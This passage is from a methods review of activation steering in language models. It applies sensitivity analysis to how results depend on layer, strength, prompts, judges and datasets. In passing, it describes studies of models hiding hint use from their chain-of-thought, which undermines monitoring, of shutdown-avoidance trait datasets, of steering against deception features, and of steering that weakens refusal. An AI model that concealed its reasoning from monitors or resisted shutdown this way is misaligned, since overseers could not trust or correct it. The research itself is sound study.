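The nesting of features in layers is harder to handle because a sparse autoencoder's feature exists only at its own layer. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) faced the same structure in a farming simulation, where the dose of the third fertilisation has a value only if the farmer fertilises three times. Analysts often fill in a default dose for the other runs, but this hides the influence of the decision that made the dose relevant. Pianet and colleagues instead keep the tree of decisions. They use a random forest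 (an average of many decision trees) to find the influential variables, measure how strongly the output depends on each, and correct for how often each is active.

More simply, a steering team can pick the same number of features at every layer, say five, and number them from 1 to 5 in random order. Every combination of layer and feature number then exists, so the two can vary independently. However, the numbering is arbitrary, and some sensitivity indices depend on it. Suppose layers A and B each have one feature with an effect of 10 and one with an effect of 30. If the features with equal effects share a number, the total index for layer is 0. Swapping the two numbers at layer B changes that index to 1.

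Under both numberings, the layer's first-order index is 0 and the feature's total index is 1, so the team can report those two. The total index of layer and feature as a group doesn't depend on the numbering either. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) similarly uses a single index for a whole hierarchy of parameters. Contrastive steering vectors avoid the numbering problem because the same procedure produces a vector at every layer.

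### Putting coefficients on a common scale

Raw coefficients are not comparable between layers, because the lengths of steering vectors and activations both change with depth. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength:

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the coefficient, $m_\ell$ is the length to which Raj rescales every steering vector at layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered activations there. The correction also matters when comparing models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the length of the raw steering vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear relation to model size.

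Researchers don't agree on the reference length for measuring steering strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures strength as a fraction of each activation's length and sweeps it from 0 to 1. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses hazards in images, one unit is the average difference between activations for threatening and neutral scenes. A full activation length in that model is about seven times as large. The strongest push may therefore differ sevenfold between two papers that both report a sweep from 0 to 1.

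Clamping and ablation have no constant coefficient. A team can instead measure the size of the perturbation afterwards by dividing the length of the change in the activation by the activation's original length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does.

### Prompts, noise and broken text

A developer who finds that an intervention works at layer 13 can keep using that layer, but cannot choose the prompts that users will send. The prompts in an experiment are a sample from a larger population and are useful mainly as evidence about the rest of that population.

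It helps to separate the request (what the user wants) from the template (the wording and format around it). The experimenter can make the template a factor and average over a sample of requests within each configuration. Since templates are not numbers, the experimenter can draw their labels at random. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) mentions a similar device, a discrete "scenario number" that replaces a more complicated input.

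Averaging over 100 requests still leaves noise when the model samples its replies. If each reply has an even chance of showing the behaviour, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or a variance of 25. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points across configurations, or a variance of 225. The total measured variance is then 250, and a factor that does nothing gets a total index of about 25/250 = 0.10.

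The team can estimate this noise by running some configurations twice with different random seeds and taking half the mean squared difference between the paired results. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) uses such pairs to decide how to split a fixed budget between new configurations and repeats of old ones.

Strong interventions also produce broken text, which a plain deception rate can count as success because gibberish contains no lies. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, removed replies that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this filter removed about 24% of the replies. Deleting so many can bias the result. If steering breaks the replies to hard requests first, easy requests will be overrepresented in the remaining sample.

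Raj instead limits the coefficient, accepting a setting only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within a fixed budget on each of three general benchmarks. On fresh data, 37.5% of the selected nonzero settings both moved the behaviour as intended and stayed within a budget of 1 percentage point, and 72.7% did so with a budget of 3 points. This method is sensible for choosing a setting to deploy, but in a sensitivity analysis it would give each layer its own range of strengths, so layer and strength would no longer be independent factors. The team can avoid this by using the same range of strengths for every layer and a stricter outcome. For suppressing deception, it can count the replies that are both coherent and honest, so that a broken reply counts as a failure.

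### How ranges create or hide sensitivity

Suppose two layers respond identically to a push of a given relative strength. The effect is 10 points at a relative strength of 0.05, 20 at 0.10, 30 at 0.15 and 20 at 0.20, and it falls to 0 at 0.30 because the text breaks down. Suppose also that the raw steering vector at layer B is twice as long relative to the activations as the one at layer A. A team that tests raw coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 sees this:

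| | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Layer B | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The layer's total index is 0.94, but it would be 0 if the team used the same three relative strengths at both layers. The layers would also look identical if the team tested only a coefficient of 2, but only because the two points happen to be at the same height on either side of the peak. Wu and colleagues found a curve that rises and falls in this way, so a narrow range of strengths can easily miss the peak or the decline.

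Khan and colleagues tested nine coefficients from 0 to 20 on each feature and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, 2 of 75 features never reached that threshold at layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. All 46 were recorded as "more than 20", which hides any differences among them. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 24 with the same coefficients made so much of the text incoherent that Khan and colleagues left that layer out of their main analysis.

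Fixing one factor can also make another look important. Wu and colleagues first steered five Qwen3 models at two-thirds of their depth, using the same relative strength for each. The share of concepts that passed the tests varied between 0.25 and 0.88 from one model size to the next. When they used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model, the share stayed between 0.71 and 1.00, and every model did best at about 80% of its depth. The second analysis also used more concepts, so the better settings may not explain all of the improvement.

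They then tested all four combinations of raw or relative units with fixed or selected settings, and found no significant trend with model size in any of them. They conclude that an apparent growth of steerability with size was an artefact. The experiment gives weak support for this, because the estimated slope was 0.22 with neither correction and 0.31 with both, and the second estimate had a very wide confidence interval.

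The results also depend on how probable each value in a factor's range is. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that changing the assumed distributions of the factors can change their ranking by Sobol index. A team that draws half of its configurations from one popular layer is analysing a different population from a team that samples all layers equally.

### An audit in full

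Suppose a team has found that pushing against features linked to deception makes a model answer honestly more often, and wants to know how far this depends on its own choices. It sets five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Layer | 8 layers spread over the model's depth |
| Feature | 5 per layer, selected by one rule and numbered at random |
| Relative strength | anything from 0.05 to 0.25 |
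| Template | 16 wordings of the same task |
| Judge | 4 models with the same scoring instructions |

All values of a factor are equally likely. The range of strengths comes from a small pilot, which should include some incoherent text at the upper end, so that the audit covers the point where steering begins to fail. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from a population that the team has described in writing, and use the same 100 in every configuration.
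2. Define the outcome as the percentage of replies that are coherent and honest under steering, minus the same percentage without steering for the same template and judge.
3. Run the unsteered model ten times on each request in each template. This takes 16,000 generations. A single run would be cheaper, but any error in the baseline would look like an effect of the template.
4. Draw two random tables of $N$ = 512 configurations and build five more tables from them, one for each factor. The seven tables contain 3,584 configurations. With 100 requests each, that makes 358,400 generations.
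5. Run 64 of the configurations again with new random seeds to estimate the noise, and subtract it where the indices include it.
6. Compute the mean effect, the variance, the share of configurations with a sign reversal, and the indices. Resample the rows many times to get confidence intervals.

Rows that differ only in the judge can reuse the same text, which saves 51,200 generations. This also keeps sampling noise out of the judge's total index, so the team should not subtract noise there. The group index for layer and feature can be estimated from the existing tables, without an eighth. Each row of the layer table differs from the matching row of the feature table in exactly those two factors, so half the mean squared difference between the two tables estimates the quantity needed for the group index.

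With 512 rows, the standard error of a total index's numerator is about 6% of its value if the differences between rows are roughly normal. Rare, severe failures would increase this percentage.

The first two tables together are also a simple random sample of 1,024 configurations. If none of these configurations showed a true sign reversal, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of configurations in the stated range have one. Noise will make some weak positive effects look negative, so the team should rerun configurations with negative results before counting them as reversals.

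The team can use the indices to decide what to vary next. If the choice of feature has a high total index, success with one feature is poor evidence about another, and the team needs to test more features before it can say anything about "deception features" in general. If the strength has a low first-order index and a high total index, no single strength suits all the sites, and the team should tune the strength separately for each site.

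### Reducing the cost

The team can first screen the five factors with twenty Morris paths, which take 120 configurations, or 12,000 generations. If the noise in each configuration's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, a factor with no effect will still show a mean absolute effect of about 5.6 points, so the team should drop only factors that do not clearly exceed this. If the judge and the template both score near 5.6 points, the team can hold the judge constant and either do the same with the template or, to be safe, keep drawing it at random.

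A surrogate model can handle the remaining factors. *Mixed-Variable Global Sensitivity Analysis For Knowledge Discovery And Efficient Combinatorial Materials Design* (2023) fits a Gaussian process to data with both numerical and categorical variables, then computes the indices by sampling the original categories and querying the fitted model. For steering, the team might use 30,000 generations to fit the surrogate. Splitting them into 1,200 configurations with 25 requests each is probably better than 300 with 100 each, because the surrogate averages out noise across configurations. Each of the 40 combinations of layer and feature would then get about 30 configurations instead of seven or eight.

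The team would test the surrogate's predictions on another 60 random configurations with 100 requests each. The whole procedure takes 48,000 generations plus the baseline, about 13% as many as the main design, but the team has to trust the surrogate. *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments* (2018) links the error in the indices to the surrogate's accuracy on new data. If the surrogate explains 80% of the variance in the test configurations, the other 20% is partly noise and partly effects it has missed, which could involve any of the factors.

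Existing searches for good steering settings are a poor substitute for a random sample of settings. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 50 trials per concept to search over layers and nine coefficients, with an algorithm that proposes new settings near those that have worked. This finds a good setting efficiently, but the trials cluster around the successes, so indices calculated directly from them would understate how often steering fails. Robertson and colleagues found that some concepts have a broad range of good settings and others a narrow peak, which would appear in a random sample as a difference in variance.

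### Deciding how many prompts and judges to use

An audit identifies the choices that matter, but to plan the next experiment, a team also needs to know how many templates, judges and requests to use. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, can be used to calculate these numbers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory for ratings by language models.

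In generalizability theory, a facet is a source of variation. A facet is random if the levels in the study stand for a larger population, as templates usually do. It is fixed if the claim covers only the levels in the study, as when the developer will use the same layer in deployment. Judges are a fixed facet if the claim is about these particular judges, and a random one if it is about any competent judge.

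In the first stage, a generalizability study, the team crosses the facets in a pilot and estimates a variance component for each, which is the variance that facet adds to a single measurement. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that calculating the components from the average in each cell of the design treats noisy averages as exact. A mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates all the components together, corrects for the noise. In the second stage, the decision study, the team divides each component by the number of levels of that facet it plans to average over.

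Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 100, and the outcome is the change in the score under steering. The invented variance components are 64 for the template, 16 for the judge and 144 for everything else, including differences between requests. With $n_T$ templates, $n_J$ judges and $n_I$ fresh requests (items) for every combination of the two, the squared standard error of the average effect is

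$$SE^2 = \frac{64}{n_T} + \frac{16}{n_J} + \frac{144}{n_T\, n_J\, n_I}$$

| Templates | Judges | Items per combination | $SE^2$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 64 + 16 + 1.44 | 9.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 64 + 16 + 0.14 | 8.95 |
| 8 | 2 | 100 | 8 + 8 + 0.09 | 4.01 |

Increasing the number of items tenfold, to 1,000, barely changes the standard error because they all share the same template and judge. The third design uses 1,600 items, but its standard error would still be 4.02 with 62 items per combination, or 992 in all, so the improvement doesn't come from the larger number of items.

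If the claim concerns only these two judges, the judge term disappears and the standard error falls to 2.84. It falls because the claim is narrower, not because the estimate is more accurate. For the same reason, a low standard error from a study with one template is correct for that template but misleading for others.

The formula leaves out interactions, such as a template that confuses only one of the judges. A full analysis gives each interaction its own component. Estimates of the components are also uncertain when a facet has few levels. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated ratings, the estimated model variance from three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with two or three judges can show that they disagree, but it cannot measure how much judges in general would disagree.

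Kishore's simulation also shows why agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of reliability. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single configuration was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Using five runs of that configuration raised it to 0.78, while using four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

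### What variance studies of language models have found

Several 2026 studies estimated such components from real data, though for benchmarks and ratings instead of interventions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models rated 141 replies that four models had given to 36 prompts, using several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination in the study would cut it by only another 5%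 at 120 times the cost.

Messing also tested ordinary confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model replies. The intervals came from one judge model and one prompt wording, and the target was the average over all three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 matches, because extra data narrowed the intervals around the score for that one judge and wording, not around the average.

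Judges mattered at least as much in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026). Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times, and the same five models judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2, the variance components were 0.63 for the question, 0.08 for repeated generation, 0.34 for the judge and 0.56 for the rest. The question's component is the largest, but averaging over 80 questions divides it by 80. With a single judge, this averaging doesn't reduce the judge's component, which made up more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score for every model.

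Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges over the answers so that harsh and lenient ones balance out. With five judge calls per question, a single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of their resamples, and rotation reduced this to 20%. "Wrong" means different from the five judges' joint ranking, so rotation cannot correct a bias that all five share.

The bias that models share can be large. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and taking a vote among them worsened the match with pupils' learning.

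The outcome can change the whole split. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. They scored the originality of the ideas and counted them:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
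| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model and prompt together | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompt's share for originality is far above its share for AILuminate, probably in large part because the prompts varied more. Some of the ten originality prompts only reworded the task, but others gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas. Messing used only wordings that kept the task and the answer format the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four such wordings accounted for 2.7% of the error variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the model's answers to it were cut off. If Messing had included that wording and marked the cut-off answers wrong, the share would have been 70%.

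The results of a sensitivity analysis also depend on which quantity is studied. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in the correctness of single answers among questions, altered versions of each question, and repeated runs. According to Messing, changes that preserved the meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance in that study. Rewording may make many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right while the average stays nearly the same.

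These shares do not carry over directly to steering, where the outcome is the difference between steered and unsteered scores. If the same judge scores both sets of replies, a judge that rates everything one point too high does not change the result. Neither does a template that makes the model more honest by the same amount with and without steering. Judges and templates affect the result only if they interact with the intervention, for example when one judge penalises the clumsy prose that steering produces and another ignores it. Judges therefore probably matter less in a steering experiment with matched baselines than benchmark studies suggest, but no one seems to have measured how much less.

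The closest evidence concerns the steering vectors. Robertson and colleagues built each vector from five pairs of contrasting prompts applied to 100 questions. They treat disagreement between the prompt pairs as noise that a better construction can remove. They found a more persistent problem with concepts whose direction changes from question to question, which tended to need more trials to tune and to reach lower best scores. If prompt pairs and questions are both random samples, averaging divides the variance between pairs by five and the variance between questions by 100. The prompt pairs then contribute more error to the vector unless the variance between questions is more than 20 times the variance between pairs.

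## Experiments that vary prompts and training examples

Benchmark studies give only indirect evidence of how much prompts matter for steering. Tan and colleagues provided direct evidence and were the first to report how much a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes and traits, such as a desire to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they built a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They fitted their steerability slope to each test question separately and found that its sign reversed on some questions, which an average would hide.

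### Why one vector has opposite effects on different inputs

In datasets where steering worked well, the slopes mostly clustered around one value. In datasets with a low median slope, they often formed two clusters, as in a dataset on preferring short-term rewards. Sometimes the slopes in one of the clusters were negative.

Part of the spread came from the answer format. Each question offers two answers labelled A and B, and in many datasets the answers are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues shuffled the labels when they built the vectors, so that the trait appeared equally often under each, but the effect of steering still depended on the label. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the accepting answer was B, while a vector for the model's awareness of what it is worked better when the matching answer was A. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than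 towards "No". A model's ordinary preference for one letter would not explain the differences between A and B, because it would shift the logit difference by the same amount at every coefficient and leave the slope unchanged.

Tan and colleagues then split the variance of the slopes within each dataset into a share explained by the letter, an additional share explained by "Yes" or "No", and an unexplained remainder. The letter's share is in effect a first-order sensitivity index, with the dataset's questions as the population and the slope as the outcome.

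The format explained much of the variance in some datasets and almost none in others. The rest must come from the content of the questions or from interactions, for example if "Yes" is easier to steer towards only on certain topics. It can't be sampling noise, because the same prompt always gives the same logits. A total index for the letter would capture its interactions, but estimating it requires running each question with the labels in both orders. Tan and colleagues gave each question one random order, so their breakdown of the variance includes no equivalent of the total index.

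### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

Shuffling the labels at least prevents the vector from encoding only a letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* shows what can happen without shuffling. Its experiments use NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. On a boat, for instance, cooking is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The researchers built every vector with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters in the test questions. If A now means expected, a vector that represents "expected" should favour A, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

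With the original labels, steering moved the score towards the target answer by 4.63 (in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length). Under the five other assignments of labels, it moved the score towards the letters that had originally marked the target answers by 3.00 to 4.13. The movement towards the correct meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was negative for two of the five assignments. Testing only the original labels would have shown a strong effect that could easily have been misread as control over social judgement.

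A larger experiment crossed the six assignments with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six display orders, giving 108 conditions per vector. The old label had a larger effect than the old row on the screen in all four models. It also had a larger effect than meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but meaning had the larger effect in Qwen (2.20 versus 1.55). In Mistral, switching from letters to numbers reduced the effect of the old label position from 4.68 to 0.32. The published results are average effects, but because the design is fully crossed, first-order and total sensitivity indices for the three format factors could also be computed without new runs.

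The finding did not hold on a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, where the average over the four models favoured meaning under all five reassignments. That experiment also used different layers, strengths and prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The result also provides little evidence about vectors built from shuffled labels, like those of Tan and colleagues.

Recording the activations before the model has read the answer options does not solve the problem. It removed 98% of the movement towards the old letters, but it also reduced the already small movement towards the correct meaning from 0.017 to 0.007 on a probability scale.

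### Changed system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the surrounding prompt changes. For each dataset, they wrote one sentence that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They either put the sentence before the question or used it as the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They built vectors in one setting and applied them in another. In the hardest tests, they built the vector from prompts that encouraged the trait and applied it to prompts that discouraged it, or the reverse.

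Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so. The rank correlation between the slopes in the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average the slopes were smaller under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. A rank correlation cannot reveal such a loss, since it would still be 1 if every slope had halved. Tan and colleagues therefore also compared each transferred vector with one built in the test setting itself:

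$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A,\ \mathcal{D}_B)}{s(v_B,\ \mathcal{D}_B)}$$

Here $s$ is the slope, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are vectors built in settings A and B, and $\mathcal{D}_B$ is the test data in setting B. A value of 1 means that $v_A$ works as well as $v_B$ in setting B. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model's behaviour differed more between the two settings, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is awkward for safety work, where steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the prompt discourages.

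The slopes also had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models, and of 0.59 under changed prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The same datasets do tend to be easy or hard to steer in both models, but this doesn't show that the choice of model has a small effect, because one model could be twice as steerable as the other on every dataset without changing any rank.

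### Building a vector from different prompts

The prompts used to build a vector are a separate factor from those used to test it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used to build vectors and kept the test prompts the same. They used 36 datasets of the same kind, with Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. The prompts could include a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples, in any combination. This gave seven prompt types, since the positive and negative prompts would be identical without any of the three.

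Every prompt type moved the average logit difference in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the others. On about a third of all test questions, however, steering moved the logit difference in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were generally hard to steer with the others. The average effect therefore seems to depend much more on the dataset than on the prompt type.

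Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with different prompt types and found that the vectors often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors can thus have similar average effects while pointing in quite different directions, so success with one is poor evidence that it is the model's own representation of the trait.

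### How many training examples a vector needs

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends this work by building vectors from random subsets of a 500-pair training set and comparing each with the vector from the full set. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures somewhat overestimate stability because each subset was part of the full set it was compared with. Vectors for easily steered datasets stabilized with fewer pairs.

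A short calculation explains why. Let $m$ be the true average of the activation differences, and let $\tau^2$ be the mean squared distance of individual differences from $m$. For a vector $v$ averaged over $n$ independent examples,

$$E\|v\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \cos(v,m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2/(n\|m\|^2)}}$$

The second formula is an approximation that works when the scatter is spread over many dimensions. If $\tau^2$ is 9 times $\|m\|^2$, a single difference has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the true direction, and the average of 100 differences has a similarity of 0.96. If $\tau^2$ is 99 times $\|m\|^2$, the average of 100 reaches only 0.71, and the average of about 1,000 reaches 0.95.

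The first formula predicts that vectors built from few examples will be too long, because noise adds to their length. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak (2025) found in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added training examples, while steering improved. For the vegan persona they illustrate, vectors from larger datasets could also be used with higher coefficients before quality collapsed. This may be partly because the vectors were shorter, so the same coefficient gave a weaker push.

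### Whether separated activations predict success

If the scatter of the examples determines how good a vector is, one should be able to predict success before steering anything. Braun and colleagues tested two predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. The discriminability index $d'$ measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering direction:

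$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^+ - \text{mean}^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^+ + \text{var}^-)}}$$

The means and variances are computed from the activations' positions along that direction. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

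$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the total variance of the positive activations plus that of the negative ones. They computed the ratio on training questions and the slope on test questions, for many layers of each model. The correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Pooled over all models, it was 0.74 after they removed average differences between layers, so those differences do not fully explain the correlation. But neighbouring layers give similar values, so the analysis has far fewer independent observations than points.

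Unlike Bhattarai and Alhanai, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the success of steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits and imitations of public figures, and GPT-4.1 scored the free-text replies. Steering reached an average trait score of 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits but only 51.4 for public figures, where a simple instruction to play the role reached 89.1. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance cannot account for the difference from Bhattarai and Alhanai's result.

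The studies did not measure the same thing. Bas and Novak describe their predictor as the size of the difference between the positive and negative activations, which ignores the scatter. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator of their ratio separately on the persona datasets, which shows how much this matters. The table gives its correlation with the slope next to that of the full ratio:

| Model | Squared length alone | Signal-to-noise ratio |
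|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model family and size that Bas and Novak used, length alone has almost no linear relation with success, but its rank correlation with success is 0.49. A few unusually long vectors, perhaps from late layers, may have lowered the linear correlation. Bas and Novak used a single layer and found a rank correlation of −0.12, so ignoring the scatter is probably only part of the explanation.

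Their predictor is also ambiguous. When they describe the statistics, they call it the difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples. That would measure how strongly the training texts show the trait, not any property of the activations.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A slope measures change, whereas Bas and Novak correlated their predictor with the trait score itself, which is high for any behaviour the model shows without steering. They also tried coefficients up to 20, and trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient increased. A longer vector reaches the point of collapse at a lower coefficient, which could hide any advantage of a larger separation. The slope studies did not rescale their vectors to a common length, so a longer vector tends to produce a steeper slope, which biases their results in the opposite direction. Vector length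 is unlikely to explain the whole result, because directional agreement does not depend on it and predicts the slope almost as well as the ratio does (0.63 to 0.82).

The studies therefore contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Separation relative to scatter predicts how far steering moves multiple-choice logits, but it is not known whether it predicts success in free text. A good test would be to measure how well the signal-to-noise ratio predicts the change in trait score across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, using the best coefficient that keeps the text coherent.

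### Transfer to new tasks

Changing the task is a harder test than rewording the prompt. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added hints, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, that pointed to a wrong answer in exam questions. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors meant to make the model mention the hint. They tested each of four hints against vectors built from all four, and did the same with three sets of questions.

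Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested. In that model, the effect depended mainly on the test setting. Vectors built and tested on the same questions raised the share of replies that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (difficult science questions). The source of the vector made little difference within a given test setting. On MMLU, four methods of building the vector gave increases between 24 and 28 points. In sensitivity analysis terms, the test setting would have a large first-order index and the training setting a small one. However, the layer varied along with the training setting, because Nguyen and colleagues chose it separately for each one.

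They also trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would mention the hint. Its accuracy on the four GPQA hints was unrelated to the steering effect. This is only weak evidence about separability, because there were just four hints per model and a trained classifier can use directions other than the steering vector.

Steering vectors for writing style transferred less evenly. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 style vectors from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Vectors for headers and for addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became much stronger.

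In this comparison, the judge and the scoring scale changed along with the task. One model scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues had also chosen the layer and coefficient that scored highest on five of the short questions, so some drop was likely even without a change of task. Having both judges score both sets of texts would separate the effect of the judge from that of the task without generating new texts.

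In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), however, vectors meant to help a model work in other languages transferred between tasks without loss. Vectors built from a test of logical inference raised the score on school mathematics problems from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly above the 76.5 reached with vectors built from the mathematics problems. Languages may differ in much the same way whatever the task, whereas a style such as using headers conflicts with the usual form of a summary.

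### Fixed layers and multiple-choice answers

Most of these experiments vary prompts or training data at one layer and at one or a few strengths. They can estimate how much prompts matter under those settings, but not whether prompts interact with the layer. Braun and colleagues compared all seven prompt types at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1. Tan and colleagues had selected that layer using prompts with the answer filled in. Vectors recorded before the model answers might work best at another layer. If so, the seven types could have similar effects at layer 13 but different effects at other layers, and prompt type would have a low first-order index and a high total index.

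The reliance on multiple-choice questions is a more serious limit. Tan and colleagues defend the format by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally agreed with free-text results. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* provides less reassuring evidence. It applied published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 models and had three language models score the free-text replies from 0 to 10. These scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180 replies.

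The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on free text (−0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector moved multiple-choice answers slightly in the wrong direction but raised the free-text score by 1.11. Only hallucination increased on both measures. The steering strengths differed between the two formats, which may explain some of the disagreement, and three behaviours are a small sample.

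## Experiments that vary the layer, strength, feature and model

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) searched over both the layer and the coefficient for five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, unlike most experiments on prompts. The aim was to weaken refusal and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias.

Three of the methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT, add a vector. PCA takes the direction along which the activations of positive and negative examples vary most, and LAT does the same with differences between random pairs of activations. The other two methods, DIM and ACE, have no coefficient because they remove or reset the part of the activation that lies along a mean-difference direction.

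### Settings that worked best

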